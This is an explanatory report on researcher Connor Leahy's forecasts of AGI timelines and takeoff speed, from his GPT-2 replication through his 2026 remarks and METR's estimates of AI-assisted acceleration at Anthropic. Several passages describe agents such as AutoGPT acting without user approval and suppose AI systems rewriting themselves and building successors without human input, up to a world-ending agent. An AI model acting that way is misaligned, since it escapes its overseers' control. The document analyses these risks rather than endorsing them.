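# Connor Leahy's forecasts of when AGI will arrive and how fast AI will then advance

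## How GPT-2 and GPT-3 convinced Leahy that AGI could be near, 2019 to 2021

Connor Leahy is a German-American AI researcher who became known for building open copies of large language models, and later for campaigning against the race to build stronger ones. In 2019, as an undergraduate in Munich, he trained a copy of GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI had developed but declined to release in full. In July 2020 he founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao. EleutherAI says it began as a chat server for people who wanted to build an open reproduction of GPT-3, GPT-2's far larger successor. From 2022 to 2026 Leahy led Conjecture, a company working on alignment, or getting powerful AI systems to do what people intend. He is now US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from AI. Since GPT-3 appeared, he has told interviewers that machines with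 general, human-level ability may be only years away.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with general ability at or above the human level. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at almost every task that matters. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and a useful one attaches a probability to a date, such as a one in three chance by 2050. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Timelines and takeoff are separate questions, so someone can expect AGI soon and a slow takeoff, or the reverse.

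### Two definitions of AGI

Leahy's forecasts also depend on what he counts as AGI, and he has used more than one standard. He described two in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Connor Leahy on AI Progress, Chimps, Memes, and Markets* (2023), after remarking that AGI is ultimately a marketing term with no true definition.

The weaker definition is a system that can learn any task at or above human level, given a reasonable amount of computing power and effort. Leahy enjoyed using it because it let him argue that GPT-3 already qualified. GPT-3 turns one sequence of text into another. Most office tasks fit that form (a complaint goes in, a reply comes out), and a large GPT model can learn most of them with enough labelled examples. He granted that there were many tasks it had not learned, but suspected that people just hadn't got around to teaching it those. A sceptic would question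 whether the effort is "reasonable", since Leahy's version lets engineers assemble a training set for each task, while a new employee can learn a job from a few weeks of instruction.

Leahy's stronger definition of AGI was AI that "has the thing that humans have that chimps don't". He gave the example of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind AI system that predicts the shapes into which proteins fold. By this definition, an AGI would not need to start with AlphaFold's ability, because it would invent, build and use AlphaFold when faced with a protein-folding problem. Leahy used this definition for the rest of the interview, partly because people complained when he used the weaker one.

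By the weak definition, AGI arrived in 2020, so there is nothing left to forecast. The strong definition requires a machine that does original research.

### A student's copy of GPT-2

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. OpenAI had trained the model only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, but it could also translate, summarise and answer questions in a rudimentary way, without training specific to those tasks. Some web pages contain an English sentence followed by its French translation, so a model that learns to predict the French words well has in effect learned some translation. OpenAI worried about misuse, so it released only a small version and withheld the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

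Leahy decided to build the large version of GPT-2 himself. He had never worked with transformers, the type of neural network behind the GPT models, or with the specialised Google chips he used to train his copy. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he estimated that the project took about 200 hours, most of them in April and May, and 600 to 800 euros of his own money. Google donated the heavy computing. On 6 June he announced that he would publish the model on 1 July unless someone persuaded him not to.

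A week later, in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, Leahy explained that conversations with OpenAI staff, and then with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had changed his mind about releasing his copy of GPT-2. He mostly kept his view of GPT-2 itself, but was persuaded by the argument that somebody would create something truly dangerous "at some point in the future" and that researchers needed habits of caution before then. He didn't say what year he expected this to happen. The copy also performed "significantly worse" than the original, as he admitted in his *Addendum*, and was weaker even than the small model OpenAI had already released.

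So the episode is weak evidence of a short timeline in 2019. It showed that an unfunded student could follow the published method most of the way, but that following it did not guarantee the result. Leahy also hadn't always had high hopes for the technology. One chapter of a podcast he recorded in November 2020 is titled "Connor thought DL was dead in 2017". DL stands for deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which all the GPT models are based on.

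### What a hundredfold increase did

GPT-3 changed Leahy's outlook. In the spring of 2021, he told the podcaster Jim Rutt that OpenAI's paper on the model had astonished him, and that he had concluded he was looking at the future of the field. The interview is available as a rough, unrevised transcript, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 033*. GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but more than a hundred times as many parameters, 175 billion in total.

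With its larger size, GPT-3 gained a range of abilities that nobody had built in. Leahy gave the example of a friend who was making a video game set in dreams and needed names for its characters. With GPT-2, the user had to type out a list of sample names and hope that the model would continue it, which it did not always do. With GPT-3, the user could describe the game and the dream, ask for characters, and fairly reliably get a usable list. Two other friends found that translations into French scored several percentage points better when the prompt introduced the sentence as the work of a masterful translator, and that the gain shrank if they left out the word "masterful". Leahy's explanation was that training had rewarded the model for continuing a text plausibly, whoever the writer, and never for being right, so it imitated an expert when the prompt called for one.

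Behind the anecdotes stood a measured regularity, the scaling law. A language model's loss is a number for how badly it predicts the next word. OpenAI's researchers had found that loss falls smoothly as a model's size, its training data and its computing power grow, roughly as a power law:

L ≈ c · N^(−α)

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants found by experiment. If α were 0.1, for example, a model 100 times larger would have 100^(−0.1), or about 63 per cent, of the loss, and a further hundredfold increase would multiply the loss by 0.63 again. Engineers can therefore work out in advance what size of model will make the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. The formula appeals to forecasters because progress no longer depends on a new idea. Anyone with enough money can pay for the next advance, and Leahy thought that telling the world this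 was the most dangerous thing OpenAI had done.

Rutt, who had spent years around the Santa Fe Institute, where researchers collect power laws, pointed out a weakness in this argument. He said that many supposed power laws hold in the middle of their range but bend at the ends. Leahy could answer only that these had held across the range studied, which he put at about four orders of magnitude. He wanted EleutherAI to find out, among other things, whether they would continue to hold.

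The other concerns what loss measures. Predicting the next model's loss is not enough to predict what it will be able to do, and Leahy told Rutt that he could not have predicted GPT-3's abilities beforehand. He later based an argument for sudden jumps in capability on this gap. Even afterward, the change was hard to measure. On some benchmarks, he said, the smallest and largest GPT-3 models differed by only about four percentage points, while to someone using them the difference was enormous. He trusted that impression over the benchmarks. He may well have been right to, but his conviction therefore rested largely on taste, as he admitted to Rutt.

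### A probability about the route

In the same interview Leahy said that, for the first time in his life, he could see a direct path to AGI. He reasoned that scaling had turned a modest text predictor into something people could talk to. The same scaling laws seemed to hold for images, sound, video and mathematics, and a single architecture could handle and combine them all. If the laws kept holding, a large enough model trained on enough kinds of data might reach AGI. He added a hunch from biology, that a human brain has the same parts as a chimpanzee brain but is three times the size, but said his argument did not depend on it.

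He then put the chance that the first transformative AI would be a very large pre-trained model of this kind at 10 to 30 per cent, which is lower than the talk of a direct path would suggest. By "transformative" he meant, on this occasion, capable of threatening humanity as a whole.

This figure is a probability about the route to transformative AI and contains no date. A person could accept the 30 per cent and expect transformative AI in 2090, or accept the 10 per cent and expect it in 2025 by some other method. Leahy's numbers made some other method more likely, at 70 to 90 per cent. The estimate is still consistent with the direct path he described. Before GPT-3 he could not have described any route without a gap in it, and being able to describe one is a large change for a forecaster, even if another route probably gets there first.

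EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*, which InfoQ (2021) attributes to Leahy, takes a similar position in defending the group's plan to publish a model like GPT-3. The post treats "extremely seriously" the possibility that the first transformative AI will be a scaled-up transformer, built without radically new scientific insight. It argues that, if so, safety researchers should study such models while they are still harmless, which requires access to them. EleutherAI would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, thousands of times the size of GPT-3, because no one could know what it might do. The post gives no estimate of when models might become dangerous, calling this "very unclear".

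### Five to fifteen years

By November 2020, Leahy was already talking as if time were short. He appeared that month on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, and the hosts wrote in their episode description (Metacast, *AI Alignment & AGI Fire Alarm*, 2020) that he believed an intelligence explosion was near and thought of alignment as philosophy with a deadline. "Near" is the hosts' word, however, and is too vague to show how soon he expected one.

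Leahy was more definite on 16 July 2021, when he returned to Rutt's programme. Rutt recalled a survey in which the median expert had put AGI 40 to 50 years away, mentioned friends who said five years, and asked for Leahy's estimate. According to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 038*, Leahy answered that his timelines were on the order of five to fifteen years, or between mid-2026 and mid-2036. One reason he gave was that progress over the previous two years had been staggering and showed no sign of slowing. The other was that when he thought about how to build an AGI, he could now name every part and at least a candidate solution for each, whereas five years earlier several of the steps would have amounted to magic.

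The second reason is easier to doubt, because having a candidate solution for every part is far from having parts that work together. Engineers routinely underestimate how hard it is to combine them. Rutt was unsure that language models would lead to AGI. Leahy replied that people learn from their eyes, ears and skin, so training on images and video as well as text should be enough in principle. He thought the idea that text alone would be enough was more plausible than most people believed, but he called it a hypothesis.

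Leahy gave no probability for the range, so it might have covered the middle half of his expectations or nearly all of them. In 2022 and 2023 he began to attach percentages to dates. He also gave neither of the definitions he would later offer. Rutt had asked about AGI, but Leahy had said earlier in the conversation that he preferred the term "transformative AI", which he now tied to the economic value a system can produce. Right after giving the range, he said that what mattered to him was whether a system could do irreversible harm. AI could reach these thresholds in different years.

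Leahy was much less committed to a view on takeoff. He described two positions. In the first, which he associated with MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, almost nothing visible happens, and then AI advances very quickly with hardly any warning. Yudkowsky's writing had influenced Leahy more than anyone else's. In the extreme version of this position, which Leahy called silly, a lab leaves a network running overnight and finds it gone in the morning.

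The second, which he credited to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is called slow takeoff, though it would be fast by ordinary economic standards. In a slow takeoff, the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas an economy growing at 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double. Leahy pointed out that a slow takeoff would feel faster to live through than a fast one, because people would watch the acceleration happen. He thought more researchers had come to expect something like it, with several large organisations building expensive systems at once. He called himself ambivalent, and said the exact shape of the takeoff mattered little if powerful systems were going to appear very soon and nobody had aligned them.

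Rutt then gave an argument for slower progress. Early writers on AI risk had imagined that AGI depended on a piece of mathematics, which a program might discover in an afternoon. If it depends on data and computing power instead, somebody has to build the data centres, and that takes time. Leahy agreed, adding only that current algorithms were surely not the best possible.

Inverted Passion's *Artificial general intelligence is risky by default* has a rather different emphasis. It consists of an interviewer's undated notes from when EleutherAI was working on GPT-Neo, its first attempt at a GPT-3-style model. In the interviewer's paraphrase, Leahy expected increasingly sudden improvements rather than a gradual uprising of the machines. He thought people would keep being amused by the improvements, as they were by GPT-3, and would pass the point of no return without noticing.

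## The five-year forecasts of 2022 and 2023

By 2022 Leahy was attaching a percentage to his dates, and his company, Conjecture, had adopted a five-year timeline as a planning assumption. In an interview that year on Michaël Trazzi's podcast The Inside View, he said that plenty of people in alignment entertained the possibility of short timelines, but that no other real organisation had committed itself to a five-year timeline and acted accordingly. He did not say that AGI would probably arrive by 2027. He argued that even a 30 per cent chance was enough to justify planning for it, because a five-year timeline calls for a lot of work that a fifteen-year timeline doesn't, and nobody was doing that work.

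The argument can hold even if AGI will probably come later, because if nearly everyone is preparing for the later date, one more researcher may well achieve more by preparing for the earlier one. The drawback comes in the other 70 per cent of cases, when AGI arrives later. Conjecture grew from four employees in late 2021 to at least 22 by mid-2023, and it would have had less reason to hurry if it had expected AGI to take fifteen years. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), an anonymous assessment of the company, argued that it had expanded before it had research worth expanding, and that its size would make it harder to change course.

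### The horror film test

Leahy told Trazzi that a rough way to judge how close AGI was is to imagine being a character in a horror film and ask when the audience would start wondering why you aren't screaming yet. He thought that GPT-3 and DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, were well past that point.

A reader on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place, replied that an audience in the 1970s would have screamed at SHRDLU. SHRDLU was an early program that discussed toy blocks in fluent English and moved them around a simulated table. It seemed to promise further progress, but little followed for 40 or 50 years. Another reader suspected that accounts of SHRDLU's performance were exaggerated. That may be so, but the first reader pointed out that the audience would not have known it at the time.

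The objection succeeds against the heuristic, which measures how alarming a demonstration is and is a poor guide to how far away AGI is. It weakens Leahy's forecast much less, because GPT-3 came with a scaling law that gave engineers a reason to expect a larger version to predict text better, and SHRDLU had nothing comparable. But in that case the support for the forecast comes from the scaling law, and the screaming audience adds no further evidence.

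### The numbers of January 2023

Leahy gave his fullest forecast to Gus Docker of the Future of Life Institute in January 2023. He put the chance of AGI at 30 per cent within the next four or five years, 50 per cent "by 2030 or 2035, something like that", and 99 per cent by 2100. He said that if AGI hadn't arrived by then, something would have gone terribly wrong, such as a nuclear war. He left the last 1 per cent for the possibility that AGI already existed and nobody had noticed.

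He called this "the joke timeline I usually give people". It's hard to say how much of a joke it was. He had just told Docker that predicting intelligence was a fool's errand, that his own theory of it was a folk theory, and that he trusted sensible gut feelings more than any predictive theory he knew of. But he had also used the 30 per cent figure to justify Conjecture's whole strategy. When Docker rounded it down to 25 per cent in his next question, Leahy didn't object. The numbers are best read as a rough statement of what he believed, with no calculation behind them.

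They can still be checked against each other. Taking the first window as 4.5 years, and supposing that the chance of AGI arriving is the same each year, the yearly chance p satisfies:

(1 − p)^4.5 = 0.70

This gives p ≈ 0.076, or 7.6 per cent a year. At that rate the chance reaches 50 per cent after about 8.7 years, in late 2031, between Leahy's two dates. That is also very close to mid-2031, the midpoint of the five-to-fifteen-year range he gave Jim Rutt in July 2021, so his timeline had barely changed in eighteen months.

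Leahy casually gave 2030 or 2035 as the date for a 50 per cent chance of AGI, but the two dates imply opposite trends in the yearly chance. If the chance is 30 per cent by mid-2027 and 50 per cent by the start of 2030, the yearly chance rises to about 13 per cent after mid-2027. If it reaches 50 per cent only by the start of 2035, the yearly chance drops to about 4 per cent. A rising rate fits the view that progress is speeding up, while a falling rate fits the view that current methods will either work soon or stall. Leahy usually talked as if he held the first view, but his numbers are consistent with both.

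### Updating "all the way"

Leahy's main reason for such short timelines was that AI abilities kept arriving sooner than he had predicted. He told Docker that around 2019 he decided to stop being surprised and updated "all the way".

He was appealing to a rule of probability called conservation of expected evidence. For a hypothesis H, such as AGI within ten years, and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up:

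P(H) = P(E) · P(H | E) + P(not E) · P(H | not E)

A person's current belief should equal the average of the beliefs they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who expects next year's news to shorten their timeline on average should therefore shorten it today.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of AGI within ten years. She also thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that next year's results will impress her and raise her estimate to 30 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance that they will disappoint her and lower it to 15. Her expected estimate next year is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 15 = 27 per cent, so her estimate should already be 27 per cent rather than 20.

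So Leahy was right that a predictable run of surprises in one direction reveals a bias, but the rule doesn't determine how far to correct it. "All the way" can only mean as far as the average, which depends on how likely the next surprises are and how large they will be. Leahy didn't estimate either. He may also have remembered a skewed sample, since an ability that arrives early is easier to notice than one that is late. Self-driving cars, for instance, were well behind their makers' promises when he spoke.

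The date is a little doubtful too. Leahy had told Rutt that GPT-3, which came out in 2020, astonished him, but it should have surprised him less if he had finished updating in 2019. He may have misremembered the year, since he said "2019 or something" and his forecasts from 2021 onward are about as steady as one would expect from someone who had finished updating.

### Two to five missing insights

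Leahy's other reason was that little remained to be done. He told Docker that the hardware and most of the software already existed. If AGI didn't come very soon, he said, it would be for contingent reasons, such as people working on the wrong things. He thought the field was two to five insights away from AGI in his stronger sense, a machine that can do original research. He expected each insight to be about as hard as inventing the transformer, which was "not easy" but achievable. He thought people with good theories and the right experiments could get all five in a single year, but he allowed more time because science is inefficient.

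Leahy refused to name the insights because he feared that doing so would help someone build AGI. He added that he was probably wrong about them, since everyone in the field thinks they know how to build it. His secrecy is understandable given what he believed, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has since found one of the insights.

If two insights were needed and researchers found them independently, Leahy would have had to give each about a 55 per cent chance of being found within the window to reach 30 per cent overall. With five, each would need about 79 per cent. These are high figures for ideas as important as the transformer, although they would be lower if finding one insight made the others easier to find.

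In January 2023, Leahy said that AGI would require two to five new ideas on the level of the transformer. Those ideas would be a substantial addition to scaling and tooling, which people often say he considers enough for AGI. Tooling is the software around a model, such as memory, prompts, tools and loops that let it act repeatedly, and it can draw more ability out of the same model.

Leahy came closest to the summary when he explained how AGI might already exist. He said that aliens with a good theory of intelligence might be able to turn GPT-3 into an AGI by correcting a few things that humans had done wrong. But he gave this a probability of "1% or less". That estimate was only for GPT-3, and a larger model might need less help.

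### From insights to engineering

A month later, Conjecture made a more aggressive forecast in *AGI in sight* (2023), a post published under the company's name rather than Leahy's. It assigned a "significant probability" to AGI in less than five years. Conjecture pointed to recent progress in game-playing agents, in models that handle images and speech, and in robots, and said it knew of no obstacle that it expected to take more than six months of serious effort to overcome.

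The five-year forecast could fit with Leahy's view that some insights were still missing. Five obstacles tackled one after another, at six months each, would take two and a half years. However, each six months begins only when someone makes the effort, and Conjecture didn't say when that would be.

Six months is also very fast by the standards of earlier projects. One LessWrong reader of *AGI in sight*, whose own median for AGI was only eight or nine years away, called the claim "absurdly far off the mark". DeepMind's AlphaGo took at least a year and a half to reach professional level at Go. AlphaFold took at least three years, and OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 took at least two and a half. All three had large, well-funded teams working on problems much narrower than general intelligence. The reader granted that researchers now had more computing power and could work faster. These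 examples are good evidence against six months per obstacle, but weaker evidence against AGI within five years, since different teams could work on three-year problems at the same time.

Other readers disputed the evidence. Conjecture had said that AI was superhuman at "just about any task" for which anyone bothered to define a benchmark, and several replied that this was false or badly overstated. One asked what would count as a "True AGI", since Conjecture had also written that general AIs already existed and were just not powerful enough. Without an answer, nobody could say for certain whether the five-year forecast had come true. Conjecture had also asked readers who saw remaining obstacles to say so without naming them. One reader suggested stating how much time the obstacles would add, which would have let people compare estimates, and put his own at about three years.

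By June 2023 Leahy was talking about engineering, and in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023) he explained to Spencer Greenberg how the program AutoGPT turned OpenAI's new GPT-4 model into an agent. The user types in a goal, and AutoGPT prompts GPT-4 to list the steps towards it, then prompts it again to carry out the first one. If GPT-4 responds with a web search, AutoGPT runs the search and pastes the results into a new prompt for the next action. It can also open links, run code and store notes in a long-term memory. By default the user approves each command, but in continuous mode AutoGPT runs commands without approval.

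Leahy had tried AutoGPT by asking it for an impressive piece of scientific work. It searched for promising fields, opened a page about cancer research, saved a class of compounds to its memory and began looking for papers on them. He didn't report that it discovered anything. He thought the system was still too incoherent to be dangerous, but that fixing this was "just engineering at this point", and he expected some descendant of it to end the world.

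Leahy didn't say whether he still thought insights were missing. He may have thought that GPT-4 had supplied some of them, or he may have regarded finding them as a kind of engineering. The targets also differed. In January he was talking about a machine that could do original research, and in June about an agent capable of destroying humanity, which might not need to be an AGI in the strong sense. The "scaling plus tooling" summary is fair to the June interview, but as an account of what Leahy believed throughout 2023, it leaves out the part he considered too dangerous to discuss.

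He also told Greenberg that the next two years would bring at least as much progress as the last two, that the two after that would bring even more, and so on. He saw no obvious bottleneck that was not "just engineering", and thought anyone who expected progress to stop should have to explain why. But even if progress continues, AGI may not arrive by a particular date. Leahy also proposed no unit for measuring progress, which makes his forecast hard to check.

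Greenberg pointed out that people are always predicting the end of the world, and it hasn't ended. Leahy replied that someone who dismisses every warning because earlier ones failed is certain to be wrong on the one occasion that matters, like a turkey that trusts the farmer until Thanksgiving. Greenberg answered that such a person would be right many times before that. Both points are correct. Past failed predictions can't show that a particular technology is safe, and judging that requires examining the technology. But they are a reason to start from a low probability, and the turkey analogy doesn't justify raising it to 30 per cent in particular.

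### Why the markets hadn't noticed

Docker asked why investors were not pricing in AGI if it had a one in four chance of arriving within five years. AI companies should be worth more, and the companies they threatened should be worth less. A forecaster who disagrees with the market disagrees with many people who have money at stake.

Leahy answered that a market is efficient only relative to what a given person knows. He imagined a chief executive's assistant who learns before anyone else that the boss has died of a heart attack. It would be silly for the assistant to assume that the share price already reflects the death, because somebody has to trade on the news first. Leahy thought he was in the assistant's position. He had some basis for this, since he told Docker about two months before OpenAI released GPT-4 that he had already seen what it could do.

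The comparison makes Leahy's position look slightly stronger than it was. The assistant knows that the executive is dead, while Leahy had seen an impressive model and inferred that AGI might be near. The investors would have disputed that inference.

He also doubted that AI companies' share prices would be high if they were correct. If AGI was going to kill everyone, perhaps investors ought to bet against the companies building it. He said he could make a fortune from options if markets were going to survive AGI, but he didn't expect them to. This argument explains why share prices are a poor measure of the probability of catastrophe, since nobody could collect on that bet. It is a weaker explanation of prices in the years before AGI, because an investor who expected AGI in 2028 could buy shares in 2023 and sell them in 2026, once other people had become excited.

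Docker asked whether a listener who thought Leahy was wrong could bet against him. Leahy said he would be happy to make predictions about GPT-4, where he had an insider's advantage, and about what GPT-5 could do with a given amount of effort. He would probably accept a set of bets if someone else drew it up, but he didn't care enough about changing people's minds to do so himself. A few dated bets on specific abilities would have been much easier to judge than a forecast of AGI.

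### Consistency, and the cost of a miss

*Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, the most detailed public criticism of Leahy's consistency in this period, was about subjects other than his forecasts. It described how his position on releasing language models changed, from withholding his copy of GPT-2, to EleutherAI's open releases, to a 2022 secrecy policy at Conjecture that the critics considered among the strictest at any AI company. They also feared that he told each audience whatever it would find most compelling. An unnamed researcher recalled him saying that he would tell investors Conjecture was very interested in making products, when its main focus was safety.

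Conjecture's leadership called the assessment a hit piece. They said it relied on outdated information and private conversations, and that it treated mistakes Leahy had publicly admitted as signs of low integrity. They declined to answer it point by point, but repeated a standing offer to debate anyone. The critics softened some of the language but kept their main claims, and replied that more than 90 per cent of the piece rested on public information and their own impressions. Outsiders cannot assess the allegation about investors because the sources asked for confidentiality.

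Neither side discussed Leahy's timeline figures. His estimate of five to fifteen years in 2021, his 30 per cent figure in 2022 and his forecast of January 2023 were fairly consistent, but his account of the work remaining changed.

A forecaster can also be too consistent. One LessWrong reader had the impression that Conjecture would keep its timelines unchanged until New Year's Day 2028 and then, if everyone was still alive, write a new strategy. Leahy gave a 70 per cent chance that the window would close without AGI. If 2035 is taken as the date by which he expected a 50 per cent chance of AGI, he gave a 20 per cent chance that it would arrive between the end of the window and 2035. Anyone who accepted his forecast in 2023 should therefore lower their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2035 from 50 per cent to 20/70, or 29 per cent, if the window closes without it.

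A miss would be only weak evidence that he had been a worse forecaster than his critics. A sceptic who gave AGI a 5 per cent chance of arriving in the same window would have assigned a 95 per cent probability to a miss, compared with Leahy's 70 per cent. A miss would therefore favour the sceptic by 0.95 to 0.70, or about 1.4 to 1. Someone who had trusted them equally would then trust the sceptic 58 per cent and Leahy 42 per cent. If AGI did arrive in the window, that would favour Leahy by 0.30 to 0.05, or six to one.

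Evidence can start to favour one forecast over the other before 2028. If both forecasters spread their probability evenly over the window, each year without AGI moves the odds about 7 per cent in the sceptic's favour. This shift is small, and what AI systems learned to do during the year could easily outweigh it.

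## Why Leahy expects abrupt gains in capability

In his January 2023 interview with Gus Docker on the Future of Life Institute podcast, Leahy argued that AI's abilities would rise in sudden jumps, which he called phase changes. He based this partly on the difference between humans and chimpanzees and partly on machine learning. By 2026 he was talking more about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones.

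Such gains could be fast, discontinuous or both. Progress is fast if ability improves a lot in a short time, and discontinuous if it skips the levels in between. If an AI went from novice to expert programmer in a month by improving a little every day, its progress would be fast but continuous. If one model programmed like a novice and a slightly larger one like an expert, the progress would be discontinuous. When progress is continuous, people can measure the intermediate gains, even if they don't have long to act on them.

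### From chimpanzees to software

Leahy started from a hunch he shared with Jim Rutt in 2021 that a human brain is a scaled-up chimpanzee brain. He thought evolution had selected very strongly for size. Human skulls are so large that childbirth is unusually dangerous, and babies are born with soft, unfused skulls. Chimpanzees are also cleverer than many people assume. They reason about what other chimpanzees know and can beat humans at remembering digits flashed on a screen.

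But Leahy said a bigger brain did not change much by itself. In his account, anatomically modern humans spent about 70,000 years making hand axes and little else. Then, within roughly 10,000 years, art and new kinds of tools appeared and spread, perhaps from a single tribe in East Africa. Skeletons from before and after look the same, so he concluded that the change was cultural. He described it in terms of memes, Richard Dawkins's word for ideas that evolve as they pass from person to person. Testing a new gene takes a new generation, whereas people can try many ideas in one lifetime and teach the ones that work.

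AI would go further because it is pure software. Leahy said that even the design of its network, the closest thing an AI has to a body, is a set of files that it could rewrite. It could also absorb what humans had taken thousands of years to work out. It wouldn't need to cooperate in groups, either. Leahy regarded human cooperation as a way of joining up brains that could not get bigger, whereas engineers can build a larger model.

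Leahy called his account of prehistory "all wild speculation" and said that one weird rock found in Africa could overturn it. The account is shaky. Hand axes predate our species by more than a million years, and archaeologists have found beads and worked pigment from well before the supposed explosion, which suggests a more gradual build-up.

Even if Leahy's account of prehistory is right, it is evidence of fast rather than discontinuous change. Ten thousand years is very quick for evolution, but it is about 400 human generations, and possibly nobody living through it noticed a jump.

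Another weakness of the comparison with AI is that GPT-3 had already absorbed an enormous amount of human culture in training, yet it was not an AGI in Leahy's strong sense. AI had therefore made some of the gains from importing human knowledge by the time he spoke. To repeat the cultural explosion, it would have to produce useful new knowledge and build on it, which is much closer to recursive self-improvement than to training on existing text.

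### Smooth curves made of sudden steps

The machine-learning half of the argument starts from the claim that a model's abilities can jump even though the scaling laws are smooth. Leahy told Docker that on some reasoning and mathematics tasks, models score almost zero until they reach a certain size or amount of training, and then solve the task soon afterwards. On a graph, each task's success rate looks like an S, flat at first, then steep, then flat again. Leahy thought the smooth scaling curves were sums of thousands or millions of these S-curves.

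A test's total score can rise steadily even if every task on it goes through a phase change. Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks, and each switches from failure to success over a narrow range of model sizes. If the switching points are spread evenly over ten doublings in size, each doubling adds about 100 successes to the total.

This explains how Leahy could accept the smooth curves and still expect jumps. It also gives a reason to doubt that general ability will jump. If AI had become able to do 500 of the tasks at once, the total would have jumped, and the smooth totals suggest that this hasn't been happening. For AI as a whole to advance abruptly, either the steep parts of many S-curves must coincide in future or one ability must matter far more than the others. The ability to do AI research is an obvious candidate, since it could speed up progress on all the rest.

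Leahy also stressed that no theory predicts how large a model must be to learn a given task. This is a good reason not to feel reassured by a smooth graph. But without such a theory, Leahy could not say when a jump would come or how large it would be either.

### Were the jumps real?

Seven months earlier, Wei, Tay and colleagues had described the same pattern in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't, and said it could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models.

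A few months after Leahy's interview, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues challenged this idea in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that the sudden jumps might come from how researchers scored the models. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument, performance jumps when a test uses an all-or-nothing score, such as exact match. With a continuous measure, such as the probability the model gives to each correct word or symbol, the same ability improves smoothly and predictably with scale.

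A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an answer takes n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent. The chance of a fully correct answer is:

P(all correct) = pⁿ

| Accuracy on each step | Ten steps all correct | A hundred steps all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
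| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model whose accuracy per step rises from 80 to 99 per cent goes from usually failing the ten-step task to usually passing it. On the hundred-step task, nearly all the improvement comes after accuracy per step passes 95 per cent. Neither gain requires a sudden change inside the model. Someone who tracked its accuracy on single steps could predict these gains if they knew which steps mattered.

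This weakens the case for a discontinuity inside the model, but its users may still see an abrupt change. A company that needs all hundred steps to be right has little use for a model that succeeds 0.6 per cent of the time, and may hand the work to one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The formula only roughly describes real systems, because mistakes often occur together and an agent that checks its work can correct some of them.

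*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others. For example, if researchers train the same model repeatedly from different random starting points, the copies can split into two distinct groups, one that learns the task and one that doesn't. The average over many copies may rise gradually with model size even though an individual copy either has the ability or lacks it. The survey also describes reorganisations of a model's internal workings during training. These findings support Leahy's claim about single tasks, but they don't show that general ability will jump.

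### AI that builds better AI

In 2026 Leahy gave a simpler reason for expecting very rapid change. In *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, an episode of the podcast Modern CTO, he said that all the major AI companies were trying to make systems good enough at coding and research to build the next generation without human input. That generation could then build an even better one, he said, and "things can go real quick when that happens".

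Leahy had already said in 2023 that an AI could rewrite how its own brain worked. But he now described the idea in terms of what companies were trying to do, and his argument no longer depended on chimpanzees or S-curves. In the same interview, he described quite gradual progress in the GPT models, saying that with more data and computing power they had gone from producing a few words to sentences, then paragraphs, and then more complex stories.

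He still thought nobody could predict where the danger would begin. He compared building more powerful AI to driving towards a cliff in thick fog. He said there was no good scientific theory of intelligence, or even of how to account for the use of tools, and that it was unclear how to compare an AI with a person. For example, he said Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was better than him at mathematics but could not do some things he found easy.

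Recursive self-improvement can be very fast without being discontinuous. In a simple example, each generation of AI improves on the last by the same amount, and the first takes 12 months to build. If each generation halves the time needed for the next, the following three take six months, three months and six weeks, so all four arrive in less than two years. If each takes 90 per cent as long as the one before, the four take about 41 months. If each takes 10 per cent longer because the remaining problems are harder, they take about 56 months. AI is building AI in all three cases, so the speed of progress also depends on how much each generation helps and how quickly the problems get harder.

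### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence on this comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

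Most of the public evidence comes from an internal Anthropic index of model capabilities. METR estimated that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

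According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

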